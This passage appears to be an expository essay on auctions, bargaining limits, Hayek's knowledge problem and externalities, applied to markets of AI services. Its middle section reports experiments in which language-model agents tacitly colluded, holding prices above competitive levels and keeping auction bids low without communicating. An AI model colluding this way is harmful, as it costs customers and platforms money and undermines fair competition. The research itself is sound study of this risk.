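Suppose a testing service can sell a test to a coding service. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 cents. Under VCG, if the test is sold, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. If the cost is 40 cents and the value is 70, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 70, and somebody else has to supply the other 30. The average subsidy is 16.7 cents, equal to the average gain from trade.

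When a buyer and seller have independent private values that could fall anywhere in overlapping ranges, neither can be sure that trade is worthwhile. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no rule can then make every worthwhile trade happen while keeping both sides willing to take part and running without a subsidy. In the example, the best rule that needs no subsidy allows a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25 cents, and it captures about 84 percent of the possible gain. The loss shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join the market.

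Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. Only the buyer had private information, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but the same concerns arise. The models agreed 98.9 percent of the time and, ignoring losses from delay, captured 95.4 percent of the possible joint gain. But they took nearly three rounds on average, against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the delay reduced the gain by 21 to 34 percent. The weakest group of models accepted money-losing contracts in 19.2 percent of cases, compared with at most 0.6 percent for stronger models, so a high agreement rate is not always a good sign.

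### Bidders who cooperate

Under the VCG rule, each bidder acting alone does best by bidding honestly, but two bidders acting together can often do better. In the example, A pays 54 only because B is bidding. If A gives B 10 not to bid, A wins without paying the auctioneer anything, and both are better off. The best plan still goes ahead, but the auctioneer loses its revenue.

Collusion can also ruin the plan. Suppose one job needs all 10 units and is worth 80, and two small jobs need 5 units each and are worth 10 each. With honest bids, the large job wins. If the owners of the small jobs agree to bid 90 each, both small jobs win and the compute produces 20 instead of 80. Neither owner pays anything, because either bid alone would have beaten the large job's. A single owner could do the same by entering both small jobs under different names, which is easy when the bidders are copies of one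 program.

The auctioneer can cheat too. In a second-price auction with a top bid of 10, the auctioneer can charge the winner 9.90 by inventing a rival bid of that amount. Bidders who suspect this will bid less than their true values.

### The contract net

Reid Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) describes the first well-known protocol of this kind for software. The protocol had no defence against lying because it didn't need one. A computer with a task to hand out acts as its manager and announces the task, its requirements and a deadline for bids to others on the network. Computers with spare capacity compare the announcements and bid on tasks that suit them. The manager picks a bidder, which does the work and reports back. The winner can also split the task and announce the pieces, becoming a manager itself.

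Bids in Smith's protocol described abilities instead of prices. In a simulated network for tracking vehicles, for example, a bid could list a computer's position and sensors. The protocol had no payments, and Smith assumed that all the computers shared a goal. It needs no central auctioneer because each manager handles only its own tasks. That also means it can miss the best overall plan, as a manager may hire a specialist an hour before a task that suits it better appears. In 1993 Tuomas Sandholm added prices based on marginal cost, in a system that let separate dispatch centres exchange deliveries.

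### First-price auctions for prompts

In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) argue that markets of AI models may not need a rule that makes honesty optimal. In the market they analyse, models bid for the right to answer each user's prompt. The highest bidder answers and receives a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. A model's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus the cost of answering. The winner pays its own bid, so it doesn't have to trust the platform's report of a rival's bid.

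A strong model may lose a prompt by shading its bid too much. If the prompt is worth 10 to it and it predicts that no rival will bid over 5, it may bid 5 and lose to a model that values the prompt at 6 and bids 5.50. The price of anarchy measures this loss by dividing the total value in the worst equilibrium by the best possible total. For first-price auctions of one item, this ratio is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, and at least 86.5 percent if the bidders' values are independent.

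These figures improve if the market has a competitive floor, which means that several bidders usually value a prompt at no less than some fraction α of the average top value. Suppose at least two bidders always do. The winning bid can't stay below the floor, because one of them would raise its bid to win. The market therefore keeps the value up to the floor and at least 1 − 1/e of whatever lies above it:

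α + (1 − α)·(1 − 1/e) = (1 − 1/e) + α/e

If α is one half, the guarantee rises from 63 to 82 percent, but it is weaker if the floor sometimes fails. If α is 0.9 and the floor holds for 90 percent of prompts, the guarantee stays at 63 percent with two competitive bidders, but rises to about 74 percent with four and about 84 percent with sixteen.

Trivedi and colleagues then simulated a market with 110 models and over 30,000 prompts, using recorded answers to estimate how likely each model was to answer each prompt correctly. They computed approximate equilibria in which the models bid strategically. The auction kept 99.2 percent of the best possible value, and 98.8 percent when the researchers searched for a bad equilibrium, while the theory guaranteed at least 79.9 percent. Always using the best model for each broad type of prompt kept 89.4 percent, but this comparison favors the auction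 because only the bidders had an estimate for each individual prompt.

Close competition mattered more than the number of bidders. The bad equilibrium lost 5.1 percent of the value with one strong general model and three weaker ones, but 0.8 percent in a similar group with two strong models and two weak ones. A platform can create competition by entering its own model and bidding that model's true value.

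The bids in this simulation came from equilibrium strategies computed by an algorithm, not from language models deciding what to bid. Each prompt was a separate sale with one winner, so the result doesn't cover bundles or bidders who learn to cooperate over many auctions.

### Do language models bid as theory assumes?

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a value for an item and told them to maximize expected profit, usually with three bidders per auction. The researchers measured how far bids strayed from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are reconstructed from published experiments.

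| Bidder | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, a small model | 38.2% | 54.9% |

People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, whereas GPT-4o mostly bid too little. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, bid almost perfectly under both rules. Both models are old, and GPT-5-mini's results suggest that current models would have no trouble with such simple auctions. But the experiment told each bidder how much the item was worth to it, and a service that bids honestly may still misjudge its own abilities.

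*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studied allocation without money. Five agents on one side, such as job seekers, had to be paired with five on the other, such as companies. In the best-known method, deferred acceptance, each job seeker submits a ranking of companies, and a program applies to them in that order. Each company provisionally holds the best applicant so far and rejects the rest, who move on to their next choice. Job seekers can't gain by submitting a false ranking.

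The experiments used GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 trials for each combination of method, preferences and setting. On preferences taken from an earlier experiment with people, the models ranked honestly 95 percent of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 percent for the people in that experiment. Deferred acceptance also gave a stable result in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting. A result is stable if no job seeker and company both prefer each other to their assigned partners. When the models met in random pairs and negotiated freely, at most 60 percent of results were stable in any setting. Free negotiation produced stable results much more often when the models could choose whom to talk to, and in a few settings almost every result was stable.

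Gemini was less honest than the theory predicts under top trading cycles, another method in which honesty is always best. Its rate of honest ranking was mostly between 70 and 90 percent, lower than under a variant of deferred acceptance that can reward lying. Under the Boston method, where lying often helps, both models lied frequently and often gained from it. In some of their written reasoning, they named the method and its best strategy, although the instructions did not. The models had evidently learned about these methods in training, so they may be less honest under an unfamiliar rule even if honesty benefits them just as much.

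### Collusion without communication

Language models can also learn to keep prices high without exchanging a message. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two models set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each was told to maximize its own long-run profit and could see past prices. In a 2026 repeat with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. In the original experiments with GPT-4, a model set higher prices after the researchers replaced its written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, so concern about price wars is at least part of the cause.

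Having more sellers, or sellers that differ more from each other, can weaken this effect. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
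| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Some models sustained high profits even in markets with four sellers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four-seller markets for 200 rounds with the cheapest models from four companies, 20 times for each mix of models, and measured how much of the extra profit available to a monopoly the sellers captured. Four copies of Claude captured 79 percent, four of Gemini 72 percent and four of DeepSeek 24 percent. Four of GPT captured none, but only because they priced above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing the models didn't reliably lower profits, although markets with one of each were less collusive than the average market of identical models. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, while Claude and DeepSeek undercut it slightly and earned more.

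Auctions are also vulnerable to AI bidders keeping their bids low. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, with the winner paying its bid. Competition should push both bids up to the full value. Each agent's average profit was 11.5 percent of the item's value when told that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6 percent when told that higher bids win more often. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* reports similar cooperation among language models in small repeated Dutch auctions, in which bidders choose when to accept a changing offer, though the cooperation faded as the number of bidders grew.

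The payment rule may affect how easily bidders fall into this pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found that simple learning programs settled on low bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. They caution that more sophisticated bidders could collude more easily under the second-price rule, for instance by taking turns winning. First-price auctions that look efficient for a single prompt could therefore cost a platform much of its revenue when the same few models bid against each other thousands of times a day, and if the models take turns winning, the best one will often lose.

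A platform has some control over this through the information it releases. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that set a price every round from a full history of rivals' prices kept prices high. Agents that revised their pricing every 25 rounds, using summaries of their own results, moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding rivals' prices and summarizing the history had the largest effects, though results varied widely between runs. But bidders who can't see each other's bids can't check the auctioneer's calculations. Under a second-price or VCG rule, they would have to trust the auctioneer to report the bids that determine what they pay.

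## What does a price convey, and what knowledge does it leave out?

Every pricing method and auction described so far has assumed that services already have a value for the compute they want. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that this assumption skips the hardest part. His point, which economists call the knowledge problem, is that the facts needed for good allocation are dispersed, changing and often unspoken, so no single mind has them all.

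### Hayek and the planning board

Hayek was writing late in a long dispute about socialism. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that machines and materials would have no market prices if the state owned all the factories, so planners could not compare the costs of different methods. Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself. Managers would treat the board's prices as fixed and choose the cheapest methods. The board would raise the price of anything in shortage and lower the price of anything in surplus, which is the same rule the coordinator follows in dual decomposition.

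Hayek granted that planning would be pure logic for somebody who had all the facts about preferences, resources and methods. In the best plan, a little more of a resource would be worth the same in every use, just as the marginal gain from compute was 4 in all three services. But each person has only a few of the facts, often incomplete and in conflict with what other people believe.

Hayek also conceded that a well-chosen panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought they would lack knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a machine that is idle this week or a ship about to sail half empty. Such facts matter because they change daily, and a factory keeps running only because somebody steps in when a supplier fails. They are also hard to send to a central office, because statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, and the right decision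 may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot has to make the decision.

That person still needs some information about the rest of the economy, and Hayek's example of tin shows how little may be enough. Suppose tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or because somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and a maker of cans uses less tin without knowing which happened. Other users switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so people who use the substitutes also economize. Hardly anybody involved knows the original cause. Hayek expected these adjustments to go in the right direction, but not to be perfect.

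Lange could have accepted most of this, since the board's price for tin would also rise. Hayek had objected in a 1940 review that a board would set prices for broad classes of goods and revise them slowly. A single official price for machine tools doesn't reflect that one tool is idle nearby and another is worn out. Lange was not persuaded, and in an essay published in 1967 he wrote that a computer could solve the board's equations in less than a second, though somebody would still have had to supply them.

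### How few numbers a plan needs

Hayek's essay makes two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that prices let people coordinate while exchanging very little information. The second is that people discover many of the facts a good plan depends on only as they act. Economists later proved a version of the first claim.

*Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) explains these results with an imaginary outsider who has all the facts and proposes an efficient plan, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. To prove that the plan is efficient, the outsider broadcasts a message. Each participant checks it against their own preferences and accepts or rejects it. The proof succeeds if everyone accepts. The size of the smallest message that always works measures how much information the participants have to share.

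A market equilibrium can serve as such a message. It lists the prices and what each participant ends up with, and participants accept if they can't do better at those prices. With N participants and L divisible goods, it takes this many numbers:

(L − 1) prices + (N − 1)·(L − 1) quantities = N·(L − 1)

Only relative prices matter, so one good needs no price of its own. Each participant's budget determines its quantity of the last good, and the last participant gets whatever the others leave. If 100 services trade five goods, this leaves four prices and 396 quantities, or 400 numbers in total. Fully describing even one service's preferences over divisible goods can take infinitely many numbers.

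In the 1970s, Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, proved that no message smaller than the prices and quantities can show a plan to be efficient. In Segal's version of the proof, any message that shows this must also contain enough information to work out prices that support the plan. If each participant spends fixed fractions of their budget on the different goods, anyone who has the prices and quantities can calculate those fractions, so economies with different fractions need different messages. Describing the fractions for N participants and L goods takes N·(L − 1) numbers, so the messages can't be smaller than that.

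Jordan's *The competitive allocation process is informationally efficient uniquely* (1982) proved that, under some technical conditions, the market process is the only one that reaches this minimum while producing an efficient outcome that leaves nobody worse off than before. Guoqiang Tian's *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the result to economies with production.

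The theorems assume that participants answer honestly, that goods are divisible, that preferences are convex and that nobody's choices directly affect anyone else. They exclude the plan that gives everything to one participant, which is efficient and needs no messages. They also need a rule against packing several numbers into one. Without it, 0.12 and 0.34 could be sent as 0.1324 by alternating their digits, and any amount of information would fit into a single number. The usual rule requires messages to vary smoothly with preferences. Walker's *On the informational size of message spaces* showed that Mount and Reiter's result holds only under some definitions of message size.

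The count of 400 also covers only checking a plan. The three services could check the price of 4 and the split of 6, 4 and 2 in one round, but the coordinator needed several rounds to get close to those numbers. Nisan and Segal proved that with indivisible goods, even checking a plan can require a separate price for every bundle. If the units are identical, the number of bits needed to closely approximate the best division grows only with the logarithm of the number of units.

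Segal's result about supporting prices also applies to central planners. Whatever method an integrator uses to find an efficient plan, it has to collect enough information from the services to work out prices that would support the plan, even if it never announces those prices.

### Facts that nobody has yet

These theorems assume that participants already know their own preferences, and dual decomposition assumes that each service already has its own gain curve. Neither requires one mind to have all the facts, so both support Hayek's claim about messages. But Hayek wrote that economists who treat the facts as given to a single mind "assume the problem away". Dual decomposition divides the facts among several services but still treats them as given.

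Suppose the second of the three services, which expected to write a large program, finds that a free library already does most of the work. Its value of a falls from 8 to 3. If it reports this before anyone has used any compute, the coordinator lowers the price from 4 to about 2.33, and the total gain is 64.3. If the compute stays split as before, the total is 56.5. The new price passes on the consequences of the discovery in a single number. But the service found the library by looking into the program it had to write, and no change in the price of compute would have revealed it. If the library would also help the other two services, they can't learn that from the lower price.

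Markets do give people a reason to look for unused resources and better methods. Somebody who finds an idle machine can sell time on it, and somebody who finds a cheaper method keeps the savings until rivals copy it. Hayek later described competition as a discovery procedure. A coordinator with a fixed list of resources provides part of this incentive, since a service pays less if it needs less compute, but it doesn't reward a service for discovering a useful resource that isn't on the list.

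### Traders who bid at random

Finding new facts takes some intelligence, but a market can allocate familiar goods well even when its traders have almost none. Gode and Sunder (1993) showed this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* by replacing human traders with programs that made random bids and offers.

Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers. The experimenters gave the buyers a value for each unit and the sellers a cost. Traders called out prices, and a trade took place whenever a bid met an offer. The traders were graduate business students in some markets and, in others, programs that picked whole numbers from 1 to 200 at random and learned nothing. One type of program could trade at a loss, while the other had a budget constraint that kept it from bidding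 above its value or offering to sell below its cost.

The students and the random programs with a budget constraint both achieved close to 99 percent of the possible gains from trade. The unconstrained programs achieved around 90 percent or less, and their profits were further from what theory predicts for each trader. Only the students showed any sign of improving from day to day, and the improvement was weak.

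A small example helps explain why random bids can work so well. Suppose two buyers value a unit at 100 and 60, and two sellers have costs of 20 and 70. The best outcome is a single trade between the buyer at 100 and the seller at 20, which gains 80. If the buyer at 100 trades with the seller at 70, and the buyer at 60 trades with the seller at 20, the total gain is 70. The budget constraint rules out the only trade that would lose value, between the buyer at 60 and the seller at 70, which would lose 10. The best pair is also the most likely to trade first, because the buyer with the highest value and the seller with the lowest cost have the widest ranges of possible bids and offers.

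This suggests that a market for AI services can gain more from an enforced rule than from cleverer bidders. For example, software that blocked money-losing contracts could have protected the weakest language models in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, provided it had the correct costs and values.

The random traders had no intelligence, but the experimenters gave them perfect information about their own costs and values, so the experiment is not evidence that a simple market can discover what things are worth. The result also depends on the setting. Ladley reports that efficiency fell in later work when traders took part in several linked markets, as a service normally does when it buys compute and data and sells its output. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten found in 1997 that random traders' prices can stay away from the equilibrium price when supply and demand have different shapes, so the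 goods may reach the right buyers at misleading prices. Sunder (2023) concludes in *The importance of structural rationality* that some important market outcomes are robust to differences in traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to them.

### What a single number leaves out

A can maker can decide how much tin to buy today without knowing why the price is high. The reason matters more for longer-term decisions. The firm should wait if a mine has flooded and will reopen in a month, but redesign the can if a new industry will be using tin for decades. Separate prices for delivery next month and next year would help, but only if enough people trade contracts for those dates.

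Rare risks also disappear when a price averages over outcomes. A certain cost of 10 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 add the same amount to a price, but only the rare loss calls for a backup or an inspection. In principle, a market could have a separate price for each contingency. The standard theory of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu assumes this to guarantee an equilibrium, but the number of prices grows quickly. Ten resources, five delivery dates and twenty events that may or may not happen would require about 52 million prices. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls a half-formed thought, suggests there may be a general tradeoff, in which sparing a planner from needing an impossible amount of knowledge could leave everyone else with too many markets to handle.

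A price doesn't show how much the buyer gained, either. A service that pays 5 for a slot of processor time may value it at 6 or at 60. Some goals therefore can't be verified from prices. In Segal's example, the goal is to give an item to whichever party values it more and have the winner pay the other party half of the winner's value. If the winner's value rises, the same price still supports the same allocation, but the correct payment rises too.

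Commitments and the intentions behind a design are even harder to express as a price. A company may have promised a client that its records will stay in Europe, or chosen a slow algorithm because auditors can follow it. If only prices are compared, cheaper processors outside Europe and a faster algorithm will look like savings. The company can protect the promise with a hard limit on where the records may go, but somebody has to remember to impose it.

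Some needs never produce a bid because nobody has defined a good that would meet them. The people who maintain a program in five years will need to understand it, but no service sells "code that a stranger can follow", and the future maintainers aren't there to buy it. A coordinator that sees only demand can't tell whether such a need exists.

### Carrying a price from one episode to the next

These gaps matter most when a job consists of separate episodes. In the earlier example, Monday's job stored a price of 4 per unit so that later jobs would not use up the compute. Suppose that on Monday the model also rejected a shortcut that would have saved 2 units, because the shortcut occasionally corrupts customer records without an error message. Tuesday's job runs on a fresh copy of the model, which reads the stored price, calculates that the shortcut saves 8, and takes it. If the fault appears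 once in a hundred runs and costs 5,000, the expected loss is 50 per run.

Monday's job could have stored a surcharge of 50 on the shortcut, and Tuesday's job would then have avoided it. But if a developer repairs the fault on Wednesday, later jobs will keep avoiding a shortcut that is now safe, because nothing links the surcharge to the fault. A note that the shortcut corrupts records when two jobs write at once would let a later job check whether it still does.

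Notes add work for later jobs, which have to find them, read them and judge whether they apply. Accumulated text also made orchestrators less certain in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. It probably makes sense to record reasons mainly for choices that look wasteful at the stored price, because a later job is likely to reverse those. Promises to a client need a record whatever they cost.

### Does AI move knowledge to the centre?

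Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. In their model, a headquarters works with local managers, as a café chain does with the people who run its cafés. Owning the premises and ovens strengthens a party's bargaining position, which gives it more reason to invest effort. If the manager's local knowledge can't be transferred, total value is higher when the manager owns the café. Headquarters can't use the café well without that knowledge, so if headquarters owned it, the manager would have less reason to invest effort and headquarters would have no more.

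AI could change this by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can use, which would leave coordination as the main consideration. With two managers, central ownership is then certain to be better if coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort by more than 1 + 3α, where α is the share of that return that the manager could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6.

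AI could also let headquarters process more information. Suppose there are ten managers and α is still 0.2. If headquarters can handle information about only five cafés, coordination must multiply the return by about 2.5 to guarantee that centralization is better. If it can handle all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so centralization may also be better below them.

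Some of their examples date from the 1980s. Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and which varieties to bake. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases show that sales data can replace much of a shopkeeper's judgement when the products are standard. They are weaker evidence about work in which each job is different.

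Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several exceptions. AI may handle rare cases badly because it has little data on them, and people may still be better at judging a situation in person. A local system can react before a distant one receives the information, which is why Mars rovers have to act on their own. Even contracts between machines can't cover every contingency, so a local agent may need the authority to deal with surprises. Laws on privacy, competition or human oversight may also prevent decisions from being centralized, as may a preference for human judges or therapists. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. They also point out that knowledge can be copied in both directions, so headquarters could send its own to local managers.

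This argument applies only partly to AI services. Copies of one model have the same general knowledge, which is the kind Hayek was willing to leave to experts, but they differ in their tools, data and context. One may have access to a client's database, and another may have spent an hour running tests. Either could send everything it has to an integrator far more easily than a shopkeeper could write down years of experience, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right that one old obstacle to centralizing knowledge has weakened.

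The client may also forbid the transfer, a separately owned service may have no reason to agree to it, and test results can be out of date before the integrator has worked through them. A service may not realize that a detail matters until somebody asks. Some facts, such as how many faults another hour of testing would find, aren't in anyone's records, so a service can only predict them or find out by trying. The case for centralizing is therefore much stronger when one company owns all the services and the work is repetitive.

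Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, makes a different objection to AI planners. Ova concedes that computing power is a weaker obstacle than many critics of planning assume, since a very fast computer might solve a problem with ten billion variables and no indivisible parts in about six days. Ova's objection is that an AI planner learns what people want from records of what they chose when they had to pay, so abolishing prices would cut off the planner's supply of data. Ova presents this as an argument, not a theorem, and says that a reliable way to discover preferences without binding limits on what people can have would defeat it.

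This is a serious objection to planning a whole economy, but it hardly affects an integrator that runs one company's AI services. The company can still look up the rental price of processors, see what customers will pay, and run trials to measure how quality rises with spending. A binding limit can reveal a service's priorities without involving money, because a service with a fixed quota of compute must choose what to drop.

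### A simulated contest

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compared a planner with two markets in simulated economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner estimated demand, with an average error of about 3.3 percent in one baseline test, then worked out what each sector would need from the others and gave priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjusted output over ten rounds as prices rose and fell with excess demand. The second, a "meta-market", added smoother prices and a larger reserve supply. The score combined eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality and administrative cost.

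| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten initial economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The planner also won in all 100 additional economies that Fernández Salguero generated as a check. But he does not take this as evidence that planning is superior, because the planner and the firms did not yet face "a common discovery problem". The planner received the true table of what each sector needs from the others, and every sector's capacity and quality requirements. Its estimate of demand drew on an average of hidden regional information, which Hayek thought a central office could not collect.

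The market also started with a severe handicap. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and no firm could enter an empty sector however high the price rose. The market's one advantage was that its firms could produce without buying any inputs.

Neither side could discover anything new, because every good and method was fixed from the start. Fernández Salguero proposes letting planners and firms search for new technologies, and giving each participant only the observations it could plausibly make. In an equivalent test for AI services, an integrator and a price coordinator would both begin without any gain curves, and the test would count every trial run and message against them.

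## What happens to effects that nobody prices?

A market can go wrong even when everybody has the relevant facts, because a choice may affect people outside the transaction. Such an effect is an externality if the party causing it neither pays nor is paid for it. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou illustrated the problem with two roads, and his example works just as well with two AI services that check code.

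### Two checkers

The first checker always takes an hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the share of requests it receives. Since the second never takes longer than an hour, every user who wants a quick answer chooses it. It then receives all the requests, and each one takes an hour.

The average delay is:

x·x + (1 − x)·1 = 1 − x + x²

The average delay is lowest, at ¾ of an hour, when x is ½. Users won't keep to that split on their own, because anyone at the first checker could save half an hour by switching.

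Suppose an hour of delay costs each user 1, and the second checker adds a charge of ½. Users switch to it until its delay plus the charge equals 1, which happens when it has half the requests. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) gives the general formula for road tolls. The charge is the load at the best split multiplied by the rate at which delay rises with load, or ½ × 1 in this example. Each user then pays an amount equal to the cost of the delay their request imposes on the others.

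With the charge, each user's delay and payment still add up to 1, whichever checker they use, so nobody is better off yet. The gain is the revenue, which averages ¼ per request. Whoever collects it has to return it in a way that doesn't depend on which checker a user chose, or the refund would cancel the charge.

No single service has the information needed to set this charge. A user can observe its own delay but not the delay it causes, and the second checker has no information about the first. The price rule from dual decomposition wouldn't find the charge either, because it responds to excess demand, and here the checkers serve every request whatever the charge is.

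A planner who misjudges traffic can also set the wrong charge. In *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017) consider a planner who expects only a quarter of the actual traffic and therefore charges ¼. Three quarters of the requests then go to the second checker, and the average delay is about 0.81. A charge of ½ would have been right at any level of traffic. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that such charges exist whenever each delay is a constant plus a multiple of the same power of traffic. The planner still has to know that power, because the right charge would be ⅔ if the second checker's delay were x² instead of x.

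A private owner might find the right charge without a planner. Knight (1924) argued in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* that the rent that earns an owner the most also limits use to the socially best level. This is true of the second checker. At a charge of p, it gets a share 1 − p of the requests, so its revenue is p·(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. But if the first checker also has a profit-seeking owner, and users must choose one of the two checkers, the first owner ends up charging ⅓ and the second ⅔. The second checker then receives two thirds of the requests, and the average delay is 0.78.

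Connecting services can make the problem worse. Suppose two firms each draft a document and then check it. At the first firm, the draft takes x hours and the check takes one hour, where x is the share of all users at that stage. At the second, the draft takes one hour and the check takes x hours. Users split evenly between the firms, so each job takes an hour and a half. If an instant transfer then lets users combine the first firm's draft with the second firm's check, everybody does so, and each job takes two hours because every user is now at both of the stages that slow down under load. The mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered this paradox in 1968, in a study of road traffic.

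### Goods that everyone can use

Some useful things don't get made because nobody can charge for all their benefits. Suppose a test suite costs 6 and is worth 3 to each of three services. Its total value is 9, so it is worth building, but no single service will pay 6 for a gain of 3. The suite is a public good, because one service can use it without leaving less for the others, and nobody can easily stop a service from using it.

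The economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that each user of a public good should pay a personal price based on its own benefit. Here each service could pay 2 and still gain 1. If the amount can vary, Lindahl prices are set so that everyone asks for the same amount and the payments cover its cost. In an ordinary market, buyers face the same price and may choose different amounts. Suppose shared testing costs 6 an hour, and after y hours a little more testing is worth 5 − y, 4 − y and 3 − y per hour to the three services. At personal prices of 3, 2 and 1 per hour, each service asks for two hours.

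But a service can lower its own price by understating its benefit. If the first service acts as if its value were 3.5 − y, testing falls to an hour and a half and the service's price falls to 2. Its gain after paying rises from 2 to about 3.4, while the total gain of all three services falls. In the test suite example, a service that reports no benefit pays nothing and still gets the suite if the other two report honestly, but nobody builds the suite if two services do this.

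Having more users weakens the incentive to lie in a market for compute but strengthens it for a public good, because one user's report hardly affects whether the good gets made but still determines that user's bill. The VCG auction rule would make honesty optimal, but it wouldn't raise the money. Suppose three services each bid 3 for the suite, which costs 6. Any two bids cover the cost, so the third service pays nothing. This applies to all three services, so somebody else has to supply the full 6.

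Pollution that reaches many people has the same structure, and *The Use of Markets to Control Pollution* (Bergstrom, 1973) analyses both in one model. With personal prices for a harm, each victim would receive compensation at a rate set individually, so victims would have reason to exaggerate how much the harm affects them.

### Can the parties bargain?

Pigou's remedy depends on an authority that can set the charge. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, replied that the parties could sometimes reach a settlement themselves. He also objected to treating one side as the sole cause, since preventing a harm also harms whoever has to stop.

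His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land, where a third animal would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable for damage, keeping that animal costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it costs him that payment. Either way, he keeps the animal only if it is worth more than $3 to him, so the law affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

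Sometimes the victim can avoid the harm at a lower cost than the party causing it. Suppose a crop sells for $12 and costs $10 to grow, and a rancher's cattle eat $3 worth of it. If the rancher pays for the damage, the farmer makes a $2 profit, so he would accept anything over $2 to leave the land unplanted. The rancher would gain by paying him anything under $3. A rule that required full compensation but prevented this bargain would keep the farmer planting. Similarly, a coding service may be able to reject a malformed plan for less than it would cost the planning service to prevent one.

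This result requires clear rights and costless bargaining, and Coase called the second assumption "very unrealistic". If a bargain would cost more to make and enforce than it is worth, who holds the rights at the start affects the outcome.

AI agents can make negotiation much easier, but checking that everyone keeps to the agreement is still hard. In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 agents hired one another, and about 42 percent of transactions ended in disputes. Buyers could not easily judge the work before paying. They could also pay as little as half the agreed price, which gave them a reason to complain about good work. Easier communication also does not remove the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for a buyer and a seller who each have private information.

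Bargaining also gets harder as the number of services grows. A thousand services form 499,500 pairs, and a person they harm may not know which of them to approach. Paying services' owners to prevent harm can also encourage threats. Coase accepted that a rancher might enlarge his herd to get a bigger payment, but thought such manoeuvres wouldn't affect the final outcome. That is less reassuring when an owner can start another copy of a nuisance service in seconds and demand money to stop it.

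If bargaining fails, Coase suggests comparing the alternatives, each with its own costs. One firm can buy both activities and decide between them, but this brings back an integrator. The government can also issue rules, or everyone can put up with the harm.

### When harm breaks the price system

Corrective charges can also fail for a mathematical reason. Suppose a testing service produces a value of 10 when undisturbed. Each unit of junk traffic from a neighbour reduces that value by 2, so the service shuts down after five units. The neighbour gains 0.8 from each unit it sends, up to ten units.

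| Units of junk traffic | Value to the tester | Value to the neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

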